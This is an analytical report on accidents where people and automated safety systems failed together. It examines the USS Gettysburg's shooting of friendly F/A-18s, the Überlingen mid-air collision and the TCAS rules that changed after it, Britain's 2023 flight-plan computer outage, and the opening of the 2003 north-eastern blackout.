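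### What Link 16 adds

The other network, Link 16, passes finished tracks, orders and status messages between ships, fighters and other aircraft. Sending finished tracks saves capacity, so many units can take part, but the updates may be too infrequent to guide a missile.

Each unit on Link 16 also sends a message about itself, called Precise Participant Location and Identification (PPLI). Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a naval blog post, explains how this works. An F/A-18 automatically sends its position, identity and limited status information. For a crew deciding whether a contact is friendly, this is better evidence than another ship's identification of the contact, because it comes from the aircraft itself.

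CEC combines radar measurements into a very good estimate of an object's position, but a radar echo doesn't show its nationality. The ship gets that from an IFF reply, a PPLI message or an operator's entry. The software must then match the reply or message with the right composite track. If the matching fails, the crew can have an accurate track of a friendly jet with no friendly label, even though the jet has answered correctly.

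### A modern ship with known faults

TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that *Gettysburg* was the first cruiser of its class to be deeply modernised, with big upgrades to its air defences. It served as air defence commander because it was the senior Aegis ship in the region. According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre on air power, the ship deployed with known problems in its IFF, CEC and Link 16.

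The crew told investigators about several kinds of intermittent IFF failure. Old replies stayed on the display, and replies in Mode 5, an encrypted military mode, failed to appear. Sometimes the ship could not attach IFF replies to CEC's composite tracks. Some IFF tracks appeared as spirals. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) says the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, but attributes the figure only to "one account" of the investigation. Investigators also found Link 16 had performed noticeably worse in the weeks before the shooting, with many losses in the last days and hours.

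The ship had trained little with the rest of the carrier group. A shortage of supply tankers on the US East Coast had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A strike group official told investigators that the group had treated the exercise as a checklist and never had time to try something, see it fail and try something else.

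Air Force Times reports that *Gettysburg* and *Truman* spent nearly 60 per cent of their time under way apart while deployed. TWZ quotes the finding that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting, or about 15 per cent. These figures can both be right because they cover different periods. The shorter period seems more relevant, because skills and habits that the two crews shared in October could have faded by late December.

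The cruiser entered the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the shooting. Air Force Times says the carrier had been there for ten days by the night of the shooting. But it also says the cruiser arrived four days after the carrier, which would put the carrier's arrival on 14 December and match the seven days that TWZ reports.

### The night of 21–22 December

The carrier group was about to make its first strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The cruiser *Gettysburg* did not help plan them. The air wing's briefing on air defence went out without full approval from the air and missile defence commander, and it did not reach every unit. Members of *Gettysburg*'s watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond.

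*Truman* launched the strikes at about 17:00. Link 16 went down at about 18:00 and came back just after 21:00. Air Force Times appears to give these times in UTC, as it does for the shots. If so, the link had been back for more than two hours when *Gettysburg* fired, so the outage alone cannot explain the missing labels.

The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans had expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded *Gettysburg*, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him and that he had called his superiors about it. A US official later told TWZ that the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, with reports of more drones in the air (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

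The jets were then ordered to return to the carrier. In *Gettysburg*'s combat information center, the room where the crew follows the air picture and directs the ship's weapons, one watch was handing over to the next. The crew had reduced the coverage of the main radar, the SPY-1, because the ship's helicopter was landing. The IFF malfunctioned, and the radar of the E-2D overhead had a fault. Some of the returning aircraft's messages went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

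Two F/A-18Fs still in the air appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". The team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles, and the captain himself decided to fire, rather than supervising a system that fired automatically.

The crew of the first jet had been refuelling other aircraft. They saw the missile rise from the cruiser and thought it was going after a drone, until it changed course towards them. They ejected and survived. The second crew, who had taken fuel from that jet shortly before, watched it explode and then saw another missile launch and turn towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the two men decided to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile passed one to two aircraft lengths (roughly 20 to 35 m) behind them and fell into the sea.

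TWZ puts the shooting shortly before 2 a.m. local time, which may reflect a different clock on board. Defense-Aerospace gives 11:25 p.m. local time, which is probably a misreading of the UTC time.

### Almost five minutes without an order

At 23:25 the carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a contact that others had been treating as a cruise missile. Somebody then said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but according to the investigation, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes.

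The order to hold fire came after five minutes, too late for either jet, because the cruiser had fired both missiles by 23:26. To prevent the second shot, somebody had to recognise the mistake and get an order to the right person within about a minute. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators held that the admiral in command of the group should have done so. The rest of the delay still mattered because *Gettysburg* was tracking a third F/A-18 as a target. The cruiser did not fire at that jet, but for several minutes it had no order from above forbidding it to.

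TWZ also reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. This is hard to reconcile with a delay in giving that order, unless the calls came from aircrew and others who had no authority over the cruiser.

The blue symbols also mean that the friendly identity had reached at least one display in the group. The legal officer may have been looking at a picture that had only just changed, or the two ships may have been working from different pictures. In either case, the group's common operating picture did not show everyone the same identity when the captain needed it.

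### Why the watch did not know

A failed IFF system can look very much like a working one. The crew sees a contact without a friendly reply whether the aircraft didn't answer or the ship lost its answer. Power grid operators have a similar problem when their alarm software stops, because the alarm panel is also silent when the grid is healthy. Stale replies are worse in one respect, because they fill the display with identifications that make the system appear to work.

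Faults that come and go are easy to dismiss, and *Gettysburg*'s crew had seen many. Information about them did not travel properly up the chain of command. According to TWZ, the people on watch during the shooting did not know that the IFF had failed. They had recently taken over, and an oral handover is an unreliable way to pass on a list of faults that may have changed in the last ten minutes. The investigation cites "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The return of Link 16 after a three-hour outage may have encouraged that belief, although nobody is reported to have said so.

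Knowing about IFF faults can reverse what a crew should conclude from a missing reply, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an unidentified contact near the carrier is ten times as likely to be a returning jet as a missile. Suppose also that, with a healthy IFF, a friendly jet fails to show a valid reply one time in 50, and a missile never shows one. A contact without a reply is then five times as likely to be a missile as a jet. If faults hide half of all friendly replies, the same contact looks identical on the screen but is five times as likely to be a jet.

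The belief that all the friendly aircraft had landed may have done more damage than the IFF, because it changed the odds the crew started with. If they thought the odds were 100 to 1 against a jet still being in the air, a missing reply would make a missile at least 200 times as likely as a jet, even if they knew that the IFF lost half its replies. To correct the mistake, the crew needed a list of the aircraft still flying, and somebody on the carrier had to have one.

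Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles the automation bias that Hawley saw in Patriot crews, except that Patriot's computer labelled the target a missile, while *Gettysburg*'s screens showed "unknown" and people decided what the contact was.

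### Why the checks failed together

In principle, the crew could recognise an F/A-18 from IFF, PPLI messages, the track's history on the ship's own radar, the E-2D, the flight plan and the radio. These checks were not independent, so a single problem could defeat several of them.

The ship's software has to match both IFF replies and PPLI messages to a track, so a fault in the matching can defeat both sources even though the aircraft transmits them independently. The investigation lists deficiencies in the ship's IFF, CEC and handling of PPLI. Station HYPO repeats an unconfirmed report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all, which would put the fault on the aircraft. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the IFF and PPLI deficiencies were in the ship's own equipment.

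A gap in radar coverage can also make a ship lose track of which aircraft are friendly. A jet tracked continuously from take-off can keep its friendly label, but if the track breaks, the software may open a new one without the label. *Gettysburg* had reduced its SPY-1 coverage until shortly before it fired, and the E-2D that might have covered the gap had its own radar trouble. These two detection problems may have led to the identification problem. They would also have left the crew with only a short history of each contact, and a contact that appears suddenly near the carrier looks more like a low-flying missile than one that has been tracked all the way back from Yemen. The public accounts do not reconstruct the tracks in enough detail to confirm this.

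The timing was partly bad luck, but the checks also failed when the crew most needed them. A cruiser has the most friendly contacts to sort out at the end of a strike, when many aircraft are returning towards the ships. That night the watch change and the helicopter landing fell in the same period. A planner who had listed the ship's known faults next to its schedule might have delayed one or both, but the cruiser had not taken part in the planning.

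The failures of the human checks also shared a cause. The watch team did not know the return plan, had hardly practised with the air wing and was not getting clear answers by radio. A longer exercise before the deployment could have improved all three, and could also have revealed the IFF faults when a mistake would have done no harm.

### How the Navy weighed the causes

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shooting to a lack of integrated training, cohesion across the carrier group and "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when you think a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. The announcement mentions no technical fault. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article later reports the IFF malfunction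 and the E-2D's faulty radar.

The investigation puts most of the blame on the commanding officer, Captain Hodges, whose decision it calls "neither reasonable nor prudent", but it also cites the condition of his ship's IFF, CEC and Link 16. It says he had low situational awareness after a series of earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, and his team could not help him regain it. The Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025, and officials have not named anyone else they disciplined. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the findings, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group, given the state of its equipment and training.

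There is a good argument that human error was the main cause. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting. If the fault alone were enough to cause a shooting like this one, more such shootings should have happened. The investigators also concluded that watch teams across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The legal officer's observation supports that conclusion, at least for the second jet.

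But a fleet-wide fault can be a necessary part of an accident even if it rarely causes one, because it may do harm only when the sky is crowded, the watch is changing and the crew is unpractised. If the two jets had been labelled friendly, the captain would almost certainly not have fired. "Sufficient information" is also easier to find a year later than in a dark room during a missile attack. Hawley made the same point about the Army's findings on the F/A-18 in 2003. Some of the information was spread over several ships, and some of what the cruiser's crew saw was wrong.

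The training and equipment problems also depend on each other. A watch team is more likely to challenge its captain if it knows that the IFF is unreliable, but nobody on duty knew. A more experienced team might have asked whether the IFF was working. The Navy's press release covers the training but leaves out the equipment, so someone who read only that would think the crew had ignored an accurate picture.

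### Repairs

By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, according to officials quoted by TWZ. They said that several software faults, including the IFF mismatch, had put crews at risk in combat, and that the Navy had also found the mismatch on ships other than the cruisers. The repairs were still in progress, and one officer said the Navy was "on a path" to clear the backlog. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives under the centre that develops tactics for its surface ships.

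Another official told Breaking Defense that a new Office of Warfighting Advantage would make sure lessons from accidents reach future training. But he said he could not be fully confident that the Navy had dealt with everything that might happen, and that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled. Air Force Times notes that redactions hide many of the investigation's conclusions, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the remedies match the causes.

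Fixing the software should make missing labels rarer, but crews will still need to know what to do when another fault appears, and they may be slower to suspect one if the system has been more reliable. Foster and colleagues describe a committee that the Navy set up in 2005, whose duties included making sure that sailors and staffs learned how their systems behaved when joined together and which workarounds to use. Their review found that the committee and the laboratories running its tests communicated poorly, and that some tests did not produce the analysis the committee had wanted. On *Gettysburg*, information about the faults was lost aboard the ship itself, between the sailors who saw the IFF fail and the next watch.

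In the published accounts of the briefing, no official mentioned a display that warns a crew when identification has stopped working. Such a warning could work by continually testing the whole chain on aircraft known to be friendly. A cruiser always has a few of these in the air, such as the E-2D or its own helicopter. If the helicopter on final approach shows no friendly reply, or shows one that no longer moves with it, then a missing reply from a contact 20 km away is weak evidence that the contact is hostile. A sailor could also do this check by hand at every change of watch.

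## Air traffic: conflicting orders at Überlingen and a fault shared with the backup in Britain

Civil air traffic should be easier to coordinate than a battle, because airliners answer electronic queries with their identity and height, and nobody is trying to hide. Controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart by radio, and a computer on board warns the crew if another aircraft still comes too close. On 1 July 2002, a controller and one of these computers gave a Russian crew opposite orders over Überlingen in southern Germany, and the aircraft collided with another, killing 71 people. On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped both the main and backup computers that processed flight plans for British controllers. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, though nobody was hurt.

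### How TCAS decides who climbs

The computer on board is part of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes it in *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) as a last resort that works independently of air traffic control. TCAS queries the transponders that all nearby aircraft already carry, which are radios that reply automatically. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, uses its antenna to find the direction, and reads the height from the reply. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

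TCAS uses several replies to calculate how fast the two aircraft are closing, then divides the distance between them by that speed to estimate the time left until they are closest. The German accident report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), lists the data from Überlingen second by second. The two aircraft were closing at about 375 m/s, so at a distance of 18.4 km they had 18,400 / 375 ≈ 49 seconds left, and at 13.2 km they had about 35.

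At that height, TCAS has two thresholds. At 48 seconds it issues a *traffic advisory*, the spoken words "traffic, traffic", which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. TCAS never advises a turn. The designers assumed that the pilot would react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute (7.6 m/s). If that is not enough, TCAS issues a second advisory to climb or descend at 2,500 feet a minute.

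When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate over a data link between the transponders so that they don't both choose "climb". The computer that detects the threat first picks the direction that is expected to give more separation and sends its choice to the other, which must take the opposite one. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Each aircraft has a fixed, unique address, so this rule always resolves the conflict without negotiation. At Überlingen the two advisories came in the same second and were already opposite. If they had been the same, the Boeing's computer would have reversed its choice, because the Boeing had the higher address.

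The FAA estimated in its safety studies that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, but it also found that TCAS would cause a few. The estimate depends on accurate altitude reports and on pilots responding as the system's designers assumed.

### One controller and a room full of technicians

A Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo north from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet (about 11,000 m), on courses that crossed at a right angle. The Zurich control centre was responsible for both because Germany had delegated control of that airspace to Switzerland.

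Two controllers were on duty in Zurich that night, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15 UTC. Managers had tolerated for years the practice of leaving one controller to work alone while the other rested. The remaining controller rolled his chair between two desks with different radio frequencies, handling the Boeing and the Tupolev at one and a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen at the other.

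Technicians were changing the centre's computers to suit a new division of the airspace. Their work put the radar display into a fallback mode, which switched off the visual conflict alert, and nobody had clearly told the controller that it was off. The work also took the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres out of use, so the same job removed both the controller's own warning and the lines others could have used to warn him. The backup telephone system then developed a fault. The controller tried seven times to ring Friedrichshafen about the Airbus.

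The lost alert would probably have given him enough time. It was set to appear two minutes before the aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles (12 km) of each other. They came that close at about 21:34:59, so the alert should have appeared at about 21:33. An audible alert still worked, but it sounded only at 21:35:00, when the aircraft were already within that distance, and no one in the room heard it.

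Controllers in Karlsruhe, who could see the same aircraft, got their own alert at 21:33:24. From 21:33:36 they tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, but heard an engaged tone at first and then ringing. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first.

Zurich's rules required at least seven nautical miles (13 km) between aircraft at the same level while the radar was in fallback mode. A descent at 1,500 feet a minute would have taken 40 seconds to put 1,000 feet between the two aircraft, and giving the order and reacting to it would have taken about 15 more. To achieve this before the aircraft came within that distance of each other, the controller would have had to start speaking at about 21:34:00. If Karlsruhe's call had got through at the first attempt, he would have had about 25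 seconds to spare.

### The last fifty seconds

The controller spotted the conflict at 21:34:49, when the aircraft were 15.7 km apart and about seven seconds from breaching the separation limit. His radio message took almost eight seconds, so it came too late to keep them outside that limit.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory in both aircraft | 18.4 km |
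| 21:34:49 | Controller orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | 15.7 km |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advisories: Boeing descend, Tupolev climb. The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down | 13.2 km |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's pilot switches off the autopilot and starts down | 12.4 km |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it | 10.6 km |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advisory: Boeing descend faster | 8.0 km |
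| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" | 4.7 km |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advisory: Tupolev climb faster | 2.9 km |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | 0 |

Three seconds after the advisory, the Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on this flight and sat behind the two pilots, pointed out that TCAS had commanded a climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot pulled back on the column and the descent stopped steepening. Then the controller repeated his order, and two seconds later the pilot pushed the nose down again.

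The controller also told them the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, to the right. It was on their left, where the copilot could see it. The mistake may have made them wonder whether there was a third aircraft their display did not show, although nobody in the cockpit said so.

The controller did not know about the advisories. TCAS equipment could have sent them to the ground automatically, but the authorities had not yet activated that function, so he depended on the pilots to tell him. The Tupolev's crew did not report theirs. The Boeing's crew reported their descent as soon as the frequency was free, 23 seconds after the advisory, but the controller did not hear them. Even an automatic message might not have arrived in time to stop him from repeating his order, because he did so seven seconds after the advisory and his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds.

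The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's plan while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Either plan would have worked by itself. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended at 25 feet a second for about 30 seconds, putting them roughly 1,500 feet apart. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found that the original advisories would have separated them safely.

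### Why the crew had reason to obey either order

The BFU lists contradictory regulations among the accident's systemic causes. The Tupolev's operating manual said the most important protection against collision was to look out of the window and carry out the controller's instructions, and it described TCAS as an additional instrument. But it also prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide presented TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but told pilots to follow TCAS when the two disagreed. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the worldwide rules, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. Another said that nothing in the procedures should stop pilots from using their best judgement.

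Right-of-way rules added further conflict. Under ICAO's rule, an aircraft gives way to one on its right, so the Boeing should have moved and the Tupolev should have held its course. Russia had published its own variant, under which a pilot who notices an aircraft at the same level descends if it is to the left and climbs if it is to the right. That variant did not apply over Germany, but the Tupolev's crew had learned to fly in Russia. Under it, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing would have climbed, the reverse of what TCAS advised.

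They also had little experience with TCAS. Four of the five men in the cockpit had passed a TCAS course, but their airline had no simulator with TCAS, and it said none of the pilots had ever received a real TCAS alert. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to alerts in a simulator the week before or earlier that spring.

Unlike the controller, TCAS recalculated its advisory every second and coordinated the direction with the other aircraft. A crew that follows the controller against TCAS therefore risks moving in the same direction as the other aircraft, if the other crew follows its own advisory. There is still a serious case for giving the controller priority. A controller may see aircraft that TCAS can't detect, and can take account of traffic that a climb or descent would bring into conflict. TCAS can also go wrong if another aircraft reports a false height.

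Giving TCAS a fixed priority is much easier to defend than training people to trust the machine, as the Patriot crews of 2003 had been. A Patriot computer had to infer what an object was from the way it flew, whereas TCAS gets a height from the other aircraft's own instruments and only has to choose between "up" and "down". The case for following TCAS therefore does not extend to machines in general. Even a fixed priority works only if every crew and controller knows it, because a crew that makes an exception can defeat the other aircraft's advisory as well as its own.

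### New rules, new software and ACAS X

ICAO later rewrote its procedures so that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when a controller has ordered something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a crew report an advisory, the controller must not try to change their flight path until the conflict between the aircraft is over.

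The software changed too, though much more slowly. The version on both aircraft could reverse an advisory in some circumstances, but it did not do so here. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and when Eurocontrol tested it on the Überlingen data, the simulated system reversed the advisories and the aircraft passed safely as long as the Boeing's crew obeyed. This change went into TCAS version 7.1. As the Flight Safety Foundation explains, the new logic deals with a "vertical chase", in which two aircraft climb or descend together because one is moving against its advisory or has no TCAS. Pilots in a near-collision over Japan in 2001 had also flown opposite to their advisory, so designers had good reason to allow for pilots not following advisories.

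The US standard for version 7.1 came out in June 2008, six years after the accident. The reference article *TCAS II version 7.1* lists a European Union regulation on collision-avoidance equipment and procedures from December 2011. Version 7.1 also changed the instruction "adjust vertical speed", which some pilots had followed in the wrong direction, to "level off".

TCAS chooses its advisories by rules that engineers wrote and then tuned in millions of simulated encounters. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table computed in advance. Each row describes a situation: the height difference between the two aircraft, how fast each is climbing or descending, the seconds left until they are closest, and the advisory already in force. The row also gives an expected cost for each possible advisory.

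To fill the table, the designers first assign a penalty to each outcome, say 1,000 points for a collision and 10 for an advisory, which disturbs the crew and the traffic around them. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the collision penalty is either 1,000 or zero, and works backwards one second at a time. At each step it calculates how the aircraft might move next, including the chance that a pilot reacts late or not at all, and weights the penalty for each result by its probability. If staying silent leaves a 5 per cent chance of collision, the expected penalty is 50 points. If a "climb" advisory cuts that chance to 1 per cent, the expected penalty is 20 points, 10 for the advisory and 10 for the remaining risk, so the advisory is the better choice. If the chance was only 0.5 per cent to begin with, the system stays silent, because the expected penalty is 5 points,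 less than that for the advisory alone.

In flight, the computer only has to look up the current situation and choose the advisory with the lowest penalty. If the other aircraft's height is uncertain, the computer averages the entries for the likely heights, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Designers can adjust the system by changing the penalties or probabilities and recomputing the table, which is easier than rewriting a complex set of rules. However, it is harder to explain why an entry has a particular value, and the table can be no better than the assumptions about pilots used to compute it.

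RTCA, the body that writes US standards for aviation electronics, published the standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018. In a 2024 presentation for an ICAO meeting, the FAA still described TCAS II as mandatory in US airspace for civilian turbine aircraft carrying more than 30 passengers. Airlines replace such equipment slowly, and in 2011 the FAA expected two older versions of TCAS to stay in use alongside version 7.1 for the foreseeable future. Both systems are therefore probably in use in 2026, and an aircraft with the new table still has to agree with one that follows the old rules on which will climb and which will descend.

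### One flight plan stops two computers

TCAS deals with the last minute before a possible collision, but controllers plan hours ahead and need to know where each aircraft is going. NERL, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, owns a system called FPRSA-R. It reads the flight plans that arrive from Eurocontrol, picks out the part of each route in British airspace and passes it on for display to controllers. FPRSA-R stopped at 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year.

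The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a valid plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Like most plans, it listed only some of the *waypoints*, the named positions along a route, and Eurocontrol's computers added the rest before sending the plan on.

FPRSA-R found the point where the flight would enter British airspace and then looked for the point where it would leave. It accepted an exit point only if the airline's original plan also contained that point's code. It rejected the first two candidates, which Eurocontrol had added. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software compared the codes without checking the locations, so it placed the aircraft's exit from British airspace long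 before its entry.

A plan like that makes no sense, and the program could not handle it. It disconnected itself so that it could not send corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, followed the same steps and disconnected too. Both systems were lost about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

The backup computer stood in a separate room and had its own power supply and data feed. These precautions protect against a fire or a broken component, which is unlikely to affect both rooms at once. But both computers ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so a flight plan that stopped one was almost certain to stop the other. This was a clear example of a common-cause failure, because the system itself passed the same plan to the backup.

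NERL and the software's supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, defended much of the design. They had intended the backup to handle hardware faults. NERL runs different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. But writing and testing a second program is expensive, and neither company knew of an air traffic provider that did so for flight plans. They also argued that stopping was the safest response, since the program could not tell whether one plan was faulty or many. The supplier conceded, with hindsight, that the design should have kept the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the main system.

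The panel thought the system should have set the plan aside and carried on, and later evidence supports this. NERL had told the panel that the system could not have passed the plan to a person, because the error prevented the program from finishing its checks. But in June 2024, NERL tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that it would have sent the plan to a person and gone on to the next one, because it contained a check for nonsensical results. The supplier had left this check out when it rewrote much of the program in 2021, and NERL had not known that the check existed. A backup still running the 2018 version might have kept working, although it would have lacked the changes made for new routes in northern airspace.

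Duplicate names were a known hazard, since more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. NERL had specified software that could handle them, but the programmers missed the necessary logic and the tests did not reveal the gap. NERL pointed out that the system had processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this combination. That is a good record, but it is weak evidence of how the system handles rare inputs, which will eventually occur when hundreds of plans arrive every hour.

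### Why people could not take over

With both computers down, staff had to enter flight plans by hand at seven terminals. They could manage about 60 plans an hour, while the computers processed about 800 an hour on a busy day and up to 900 at the peak.

The controllers' system held four hours of processed data, enough to last until 12:32. In that time the computers would have processed 4 × 800 = 3,200 plans. People could enter at most 4 × 60 = 240, enough for 18 minutes of normal traffic. Entering the remaining 2,960 would have taken another 49 hours, even if no more had arrived. To keep pace, NERL would have needed about 93 terminals instead of seven, with trained staff at every one.

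In practice the position was worse, because the stored data went out of date as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff had to correct the plans of aircraft already in the air before they could enter new ones. NERL estimated that after about two hours the corrections alone would be more than staff could handle, however much data the system had stored. The same kind of calculation applies wherever a few people back up a fast automated system, as when many robotaxis need remote help at once.

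A fallback that can't keep up with the normal workload is still safe if somebody reduces the workload. NERL and Eurocontrol limited flights to 360 an hour from 11:00, to 60 from about 12:30, just as the stored data ran out, and to 30 from 13:00. The limits could hold back only aircraft still on the ground in Europe and nearby, so those already on their way from elsewhere kept coming. No safety incident was reported as a direct result of the failure. The many cancellations that followed took days to clear and cost airlines, passengers and others an estimated £75 million to £100 million.

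The repair took hours because each time engineers restarted FPRSA-R, it received the same plan and stopped again. A separate message system held the plan at the front of a queue and removed a message only after FPRSA-R had finished processing it. The engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home and did not reach the site until 11:47. NERL's staff held their first call with the supplier at 12:39, seven minutes after the stored data had run out. By 12:58 the supplier's engineers had told them to isolate the message, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

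NERL calculated that replacing 80 per cent of the automatic capacity by hand during the busy months would take about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year. A failure like the one in 2023 costs as much as seven to nine years of those salaries, so the extra staff would pay for themselves only if such failures were fairly frequent. NERL also expected so much typing to introduce more errors. The panel accepted that a full manual replacement was not worth the money, and asked NERL to look for cheaper ways to keep traffic moving. It would have been far cheaper to set aside the faulty flight plan, which one person at one terminal could have entered in about seven minutes at the normal manual rate.

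## Power grids: local protection and wide blackouts

Power grid operators have little time to respond to a failure, because generators have to produce most electricity at the moment people use it. When Britain's flight-planning computers stopped in 2023, by comparison, staff had four hours of stored data to work from. Grids contain thousands of automatic switches that disconnect a line or a generator to protect it from damage. On 14 August 2003, these switches spread a local failure in Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. On 28 April 2025, generators in Spain disconnected one after another because the voltage was too high, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power.

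### Control rooms and relays

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how a control room monitors the grid. Instruments at power plants and substations measure voltage and power flow and record whether each circuit breaker is open. They send their readings every few seconds or, in some places, every few minutes. The readings contain errors and gaps, so many control rooms use a *state estimator*, a program that calculates the voltages and flows that best fit the readings and the laws of physics.

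Suppose the meters at a substation show 500 MW flowing in and 290 MW and 180 MW flowing out. A substation stores nothing, so the missing 30 MW must be measurement error. If the three meters are equally reliable, the estimator spreads the error evenly and estimates 490 MW in, and 300 MW and 190 MW out. The estimator also needs a correct list of the lines in service. If the list includes a line that has failed, there may be no set of flows that fits the readings, and the estimator then gives no usable answer.

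Another program uses the estimated state of the grid to work out what would happen if any one important line or generator failed next. Under the *N-1 rule*, the grid must be able to survive any such loss. In 2003, operators had 30 minutes after a loss to make the grid able to survive another.

A *protective relay* works much faster and uses only measurements from its own end of a line. Many relays divide the voltage by the current, because a short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current. When the ratio falls far enough, the relay opens a circuit breaker, sometimes in less than a tenth of a second and without an order from the control room. But a heavy overload also lowers the ratio. If the voltage drops by 10 per cent and the current rises by half, the ratio falls to 0.9 / 1.5, or 60 per cent of its usual value. Engineers set some relays to react to faults well beyond the far end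 of the line, as a backup for other relays, which makes them more likely to trip during an overload.

### How one failure overloads the rest

In a simple example, three identical lines each bring 300 MW into a city and can carry up to 400 MW. One line touches a tree, and its relay disconnects it. The other two now carry 450 MW each, which is over their limit. If a relay disconnects one of them, the last line has to carry all 900 MW and its relay disconnects it too, so the whole city loses power although only one line had a fault.

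Operators could have stopped this cascade after the first failure by disconnecting 100 MW of customer demand. After the second failure, they would have had to disconnect 500 MW. They were already breaking the N-1 rule before the first failure, because any two of the lines could carry only 800 MW, which was 100 MW less than customers were using.

Real lines rarely share a load equally. Power divides among the available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is their opposition to alternating current. Suppose the city needs only 700 MW, but one of the lines has twice the impedance of the other two. The lines carry 280, 280 and 140 MW. If a low-impedance line fails, the remaining low-impedance line carries 467 MW and the high-impedance line carries 233 MW. The first is over its limit, while the second has 167 MW to spare. In most places, operators can shift power between them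 only by changing what generators produce or what customers use.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003: an hour to act

The utility FirstEnergy ran the grid in northern Ohio, and American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighboring one. A regional coordinator called MISO oversaw FirstEnergy and 36 other control areas, while another coordinator, PJM, oversaw AEP.

MISO lost its state estimator first. At about 12:15 the estimator gave a poor result because its list included a line that had failed. An analyst switched off the automatic five-minute runs and corrected the list, then forgot to switch the runs back on and went to lunch. When staff restored them at about 14:40, the estimator failed again, because another line had gone out of service and MISO did not receive its status automatically. The estimator was not fully back in use until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

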